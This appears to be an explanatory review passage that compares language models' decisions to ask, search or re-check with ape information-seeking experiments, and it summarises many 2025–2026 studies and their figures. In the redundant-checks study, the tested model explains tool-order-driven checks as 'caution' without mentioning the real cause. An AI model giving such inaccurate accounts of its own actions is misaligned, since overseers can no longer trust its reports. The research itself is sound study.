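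**value of the reply = log p(correct answer, with the reply) − log p(correct answer, without it)**

A separate, fixed model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reply's value is ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4. If the probability stays at 0.2, the value is zero, even if the question sounded polite or relevant.

Other methods also reward questions for what they achieve. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts with a complete description, hides some details from the model, and rewards questions by how much they help recover a useful result. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) rewards a question by how far the reply shifts the model's beliefs towards the user's true goal.

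Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a simpler reward. The model earned 0.3 for each question that matched a planted gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it found. Even without the final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward if its chance of matching a gap is above 25%, because 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75 × 0.1. The model can therefore gain from asking even when most of its questions are wasted.

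Nevertheless, the trained model found more gaps and wasted a smaller share of its questions, so it didn't find them just by asking more. Training on software tasks also helped with database tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it couldn't resolve by itself. But it may instead have learned to recognize planted gaps, since people created the gaps in both kinds of task by the same procedure. All the tasks contained gaps, so the results also don't show whether the model would avoid asking questions when a request was complete.

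*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a model that matched GPT-5's results on incomplete software tasks with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Its training rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that users could answer. This is good evidence that the model's questions were more relevant and answerable, but again only for requests that left something out.

Selective questions can also come from a procedure outside the model. *CONTRA* (2026) has a coding agent write programs based on different possible answers to a question, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. This is a practical way to avoid asking about details that don't matter, but as with the separate classifier for tool calls, greater selectivity would be little evidence that the model itself recognizes when it lacks information.

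*CLEAT* (2026) gives more direct evidence of selectivity because its test includes complete instructions. The trained model asked about 85.6% of the vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95% of all instructions. The rate of needless questions these figures imply depends on what share of the instructions were vague. If half were, the model must have asked about roughly 18% of the complete ones, a selectivity of about 68 points. If nine in ten were, it must have asked about 31% of the complete ones, a selectivity of about 55 points. In both cases, the model asked much more often when something was missing. Other methods tested asked about vague instructions at similar rates but were less accurate overall, so some of them must have asked more needless questions.

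## Do cost, stakes and useless sources change a model's searching as they change an ape's looking?

Most of the models tested respond to cost, stakes and useless sources less sensibly than apes do. They tend to ask for help more often when less sure of an answer, but charging for help has little effect, and many keep searching a source after judging its results useless. Some do better when they can reason first or when someone tells them how accurate they are.

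### When does a priced search pay?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent answers one group of questions correctly 60% of the time from memory and another group 95% of the time. Searching raises its accuracy to 98% in both groups. The rule for when a look is worth its cost can be rewritten as a threshold, which *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives for an agent that can hand its task to a more reliable one:

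**search when accuracy from memory < accuracy after searching − (price of searching / cost of an error)**

If the agent loses 0.10 points for searching and 1 point for an error, the threshold is 0.98 − 0.10 = 0.88, so it should search before answering the first group and answer the second from memory. The table shows the threshold for other search and error penalties.

| Price of searching | An error costs 1 point | An error costs 5 points |
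|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97%: search for both groups | 97.8%: search for both groups |
| 0.10 | 88%: search only for the 60% group | 96%: search for both groups |
| 0.50 | 48%: search for neither group | 88%: search only for the 60% group |

As the price of searching rises, an agent that tracks its own accuracy should first give up searching on the group of questions it answers with 95% accuracy unaided. Suppose an agent searches on 90% of the questions in both groups at the lowest price. If a price of 0.10 reduces this to 45% in both groups, the agent is sensitive to price but not to its own accuracy. If it still searches on 90% of the lower-accuracy group but only 10% of the 95% group, its selectivity, the difference between the two search rates, has risen from 0 to 80 percentage points.

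Even this pattern wouldn't show that the agent has a thought about its own accuracy. Competing tendencies to search and to answer could produce it, just as competing tendencies could explain how the apes behaved with the awkward tubes.

### Do models search less when it costs more?

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 questions, each with four possible answers. A model could answer or consult an expert whose accuracy was given in the prompt. A correct answer earned 1 point whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting lowered the score by a fixed amount plus a penalty for waiting. The researchers also measured each model's confidence in a separate run without the expert and adjusted it to match how often the model was right. This let them estimate whether consulting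 was worthwhile on each question.

All seven models asked more often when they were less confident. With no waiting charge, they asked on 38% to 98% of the tenth of questions they were least sure of, and on 0% to 52% of the tenth they were most sure of.

The models responded much worse to the charge for waiting. A charge of 0.1 points should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but four of the models asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often. At the highest charge, 1.5 points, a model that asked the expert ended with −0.5 points at best, while one that answered wrongly without asking would have ended with 0. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of trials.

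When looking became harder, Call's apes mainly gave up looks they didn't need. The models did not cut back on asking most where they already knew the answer. The charge made five models ask more often at every level of confidence. When the charge was 0.1, Qwen3-32B asked on 84% of the questions it was surest of, although asking was worthwhile on at most 5% of them.

The exact rates may be too high. The option to consult was always number 5 in the main experiment, and a model may favour that number. In a follow-up that varied the numbering and used science questions, Gemma-4-E4B-it asked on 12% of trials at the highest charge, compared with 56% in the main experiment. But a preference for 5 can't explain why asking increased when a charge appeared. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning and had excluded models that almost always or almost never asked when help was free. The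 problem is common but not universal. In a wider test of 46 models, 28 asked reliably more than 5% of the time when asking guaranteed a loss, and 16 asked reliably more than half the time.

The models seem to ask when it lowers their expected score partly because they have trouble combining the numbers. In a separate task without factual questions, all seven read the penalty for asking correctly on at least 97% of trials. But when they had to use the penalty and the two accuracies to choose the better action, they were right only 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for always choosing the same action. When given both expected scores, they were right 83% to nearly 100% of the time. Asking when it lowers the expected score is therefore weak evidence that a model has no usable sense of what it knows, since it may have one and still miscalculate.

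The wording also affects how often models ask. Adding that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, made five of the seven models ask more often, by up to 23 percentage points. Mentioning a penalty for waiting may also have made models ask more, by drawing attention to the expert.

Reasoning makes a model's searching somewhat more sensitive to the penalty for it. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 1,000 questions about obscure facts and a retrieval tool. Using the tool multiplied the reward by a stated discount between 0.1 and 0.65. Without reasoning, the model retrieved on 97.7% of questions, almost regardless of the discount. With reasoning, it retrieved on 61.4% but adapted only weakly to the discount. When they also gave it an estimate of its chance of being right, it retrieved about as often overall (65.3%), but much more often when retrieval reduced the reward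 less.

The researchers produced the estimates by adjusting the model's stated confidence using its actual results. The model could answer only 23% of the questions without retrieval, so an estimate of 23% for every question would also have been well calibrated, and might have been enough to make it respond to price. The result therefore doesn't show that the model knew which questions it could answer and only needed its confidence rescaled. A study by You and colleagues found something similar when a fixed rule, rather than the model, chose between the model's answer and the expert's. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own choices, but it did just as well using one average accuracy per model as using a separate confidence for each question.

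Wu and colleagues also report that models use a limited number of searches poorly. But they imposed the limit by counting only the first searches each model made. A model that chose separately for each question couldn't have saved a search for a later question that needed it more.

### Do they check more when a mistake is expensive?

Apes looked more often when they could lose a grape than when they could lose a piece of carrot. In the closest tests of models, the model can ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, had models predict, for example, whether a hotel guest would cancel or a lender would approve a loan, and then either act on the prediction or pass the decision to a person. The models were also told how accurate a simple statistical rule was in such cases.

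If a wrong action is four times as bad as passing the decision on, the model should pass it on whenever its accuracy is below 75%. The table shows how often two models made the better choice.

| Model | Cost not stated, little or no reasoning | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

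Both models could therefore take the stakes into account, though Qwen needed to reason to do so. But a model that compares the "91%" in its prompt with 75% isn't using its own uncertainty. When the prompt didn't state their accuracy, the models had to rely on their own estimates of how likely they were to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the accuracy each model was assuming from how often it passed decisions on. GPT-5-mini's assumed accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but its error ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high across particular kinds of case. A model like this may pass decisions on about as often as it should overall, but still do so in the wrong cases.

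A study by You and colleagues raised the stakes differently, by deducting points for wrong unaided answers instead of for consulting. The models' response to cost changed less than the scoring rules implied it should, and in two models it changed in the wrong direction.

Some more recent models do react to large sums of money, at least in gambles. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measures how much of a gamble's average value a model will give up to avoid the risk. For Claude Sonnet 5, this rose from about 10% when the gamble was worth $10 to 24% when it was worth $10 million. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed a smaller rise, while Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed close to zero.

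None of these experiments gave a model a real search tool and varied only the penalty for a mistake. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) has a scoring scheme that would suit such a test, but its models can only answer or refuse. In one version, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8. In another, a correct answer earns 8 and a wrong one loses 1. If a search tool were added, a model that tracked its accuracy should search more in the first version, mainly on questions where it had a good but uncertain answer.

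### Do they stop when no search could help?

Rhesus macaques rarely went to the middle of a tube when there was no opening there to look through. An unanswerable question puts a model in a similar position, except that the model may need to search before it can tell that the question has no answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* pairs unanswerable questions, such as who won the 2030 World Cup, with similar answerable ones, such as where the last World Cup took place. Its 1,188 questions are matched for length and topic, so the wording gives fewer clues than it did in the test with textbook questions and news.

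Giving nine models a search tool raised their average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer fell, on average, from 54.7% to 47.7%. Most of these models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may do better.

The search results seem to explain much of this. Six models declined 89% to 99% of the unanswerable questions when every informative document they found suggested that there was no answer, but only 16% to 20% when every such document seemed to support one. Documents suggesting that there was no answer were rare, because people seldom write down that something is unknown. The researchers didn't assign the documents at random, so some of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Still, a model searching for a nonexistent answer can find plausible text, whereas a macaque at a closed tube sees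 nothing that looks like food.

A broken search tool allows a cleaner test. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven models questions that required two facts and allowed them eight actions each. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph meant for another question. In some runs it recovered after one, two or three failures, so giving up immediately wasn't always right.

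The researchers asked each model, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether each result was useful. When the tool was failing, the models rated its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven models answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, though it got 114 of the 284 right when forced to answer.

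The original instructions made this behaviour more reasonable than it looks. They didn't mention the limit of eight actions, or that an unanswered question would count as wrong, or that the model could answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore added information step by step:

- With permission to answer from memory, Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but often before the tool had had a chance to recover.
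- With a stated limit and a countdown, the three smallest models tended to answer on their last action. When the limit doubled to 16 actions, they roughly doubled their searches and got no more answers right.
- With a price of 0.05 per search as well, these models still waited for the deadline.
- With a running count of useless results in view, they still didn't base their stopping on the count.

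The researchers compared decisions at the same step to separate stopping because of the evidence from stopping because time had passed. A model that learns from failure should be more likely to stop if every result so far has been useless than if one was useful. None of the open models showed this pattern without extra instructions. That may be reasonable, since a model with one useful result has more to base an answer on. But when the researchers allowed for this in a further analysis, they found that each additional useless result made the three smallest models slightly less likely to answer.

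Claude Sonnet 5 did better in a test on 100 questions, where its chance of answering was about 12 percentage points higher after a longer run of failures. But it still used up all its actions on 45% of the questions where it had judged five results in a row useless.

When a second, working search tool was available, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched for only 17% of questions by its fourth action. Some models therefore seem to have trouble answering without evidence, while others are slow to leave a failing source even when they have a better one.

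### Do they look up what is already in front of them?

In Yin's *Redundant Checks Before Action* (2026), a model had to open a simulated door. A list in the prompt showed which key worked, and the instructions said that the model could open the door directly or first inspect a key, which would only repeat what was on the list. The model, DeepSeek's deepseek-flash, inspected a key first in 14 of 48 sessions. In three of those 14, it had already named the working key in its reply.

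Yin then put a short exchange before the task, in which the user remarked that penguins are birds and the assistant acknowledged it. The model now made no inspections in 48 sessions. In a follow-up with two working keys, it inspected before opening anything in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection tool was listed first, but in only 1 of 12 when the opening tool was listed first. When Yin asked about some of these choices, the model explained its checks as caution and never mentioned the order of the tools.

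Penguins and the order of the tools don't affect whether the model knows which key works, so these checks are poor evidence of uncertainty. The experiment tested one model with its reasoning switched off, and the prompt always contained the answer, so it can't show whether the model would have checked more often if the list had left out the working key. Redundant checks also occur in ordinary agent work. *CARE-PO* (2026) classifies them as over-verification, when an agent keeps confirming a fact it has already established, and blind retry, when it repeats almost the same call and gets almost the same result.

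None of these experiments tests inference, which apes sometimes use when they choose the last tube without looking inside. To test it, researchers could ask a model which of three suppliers made a faulty part, and provide documents that rule out two of them. In a matched version, the documents would rule out only one. A selective model should search in the second version but not in the first. Researchers would also need to remove the search tool and check that the model can work out the answer when two suppliers have been ruled out. Otherwise, the model might search only because it missed the inference.

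### Do they check again when a document contradicts them?

Apes looked again when a second view of two rewards contradicted the first. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models web search results rewritten to support a false answer, such as naming a former German chancellor as the current one. The models repeated the false answer in 68.0% of cases, and in 56.4% even when they had answered the question correctly without searching. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, each repeated it in between 33% and 40% of the cases they had answered correctly without searching.

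Relying on a search result over memory is often sensible, because the world changes after training ends. But the models also dropped correct answers more than half the time on facts that never change. All 14 correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after receiving false search results.

On average, the models made more tool calls when the results were false, particularly when the tool was an arithmetic program. This looks like the apes' second look, but the comparison includes questions the models couldn't answer from memory, where a false document wouldn't contradict anything they had stored. If false results led to more extra searches on questions a model knew than on questions it didn't, that would be better evidence that the conflict caused the extra searches. Each question also had one fixed false answer, so a model that searched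 again could find the same error, making it seem more credible.

Noticing a conflict often didn't change the answer. When two Qwen models adopted a false arithmetic result, their written reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of cases and included the correct number in 64% to 73%. Telling six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their use of false search results only from 75.4% to 70.0%.

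### Where does the comparison with apes break down?

Researchers can repeat a trial with a model far more often than with an ape. You et al. put each of seven models through nearly 124,000 combinations of question and price, while Call and Carpenter's first six apes had 128 trials each. A model that starts each trial in a new conversation also can't learn from the previous one, so it can't pick up a habit the way a chimpanzee might after happening to peer into a tube. But the extra trials don't add subjects, and five of the seven models come from the Qwen family, so they may share habits from training.

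Offering a tool can also change what a model is able to answer, whereas the chance to look presumably doesn't make an ape forget where the food is. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) took 2,945 correct answers and repeated the questions with an unnecessary tool available. The models then got 1,056 of them (36%) wrong, often without calling the tool. One had correctly identified an anemometer, but with the tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Some of these errors may be ordinary variation between runs, which could only lower the score because every answer started out correct. Even so, researchers usually decide what a model knows by running it without tools, which may not show what it can answer when a tool is available.

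An ape wants the grape whatever the experimenter says, whereas points in a prompt matter to a model only if training has made it pursue them. Reminding the models to maximise their score didn't solve this, since Gemma-4-E4B-it still asked for help 12 percentage points more often after the first charge. The nearest equivalent to food is the reward during training, which in SAAS was lower when the model searched needlessly. You et al. trained three models to take accuracy and the charge into account, which cut the points they lost through bad choices by 59% to 87% on new questions. But the models also became less consistent across cases where different combinations of accuracy and charge made help equally valuable. They had apparently learned to respond to the numbers without always combining them correctly.

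Finally, the experimenters told the models the price of searching in words, while an ape discovers how awkward a tube is by bending down to it. Stated prices test reading and arithmetic as well as the decision to search. A closer equivalent would be a search tool that often fails and has to be called several times, with a prompt that doesn't mention this. The model would then have to discover the difficulty by using the tool, and researchers could see whether the first searches it gave up were those for answers it already had.
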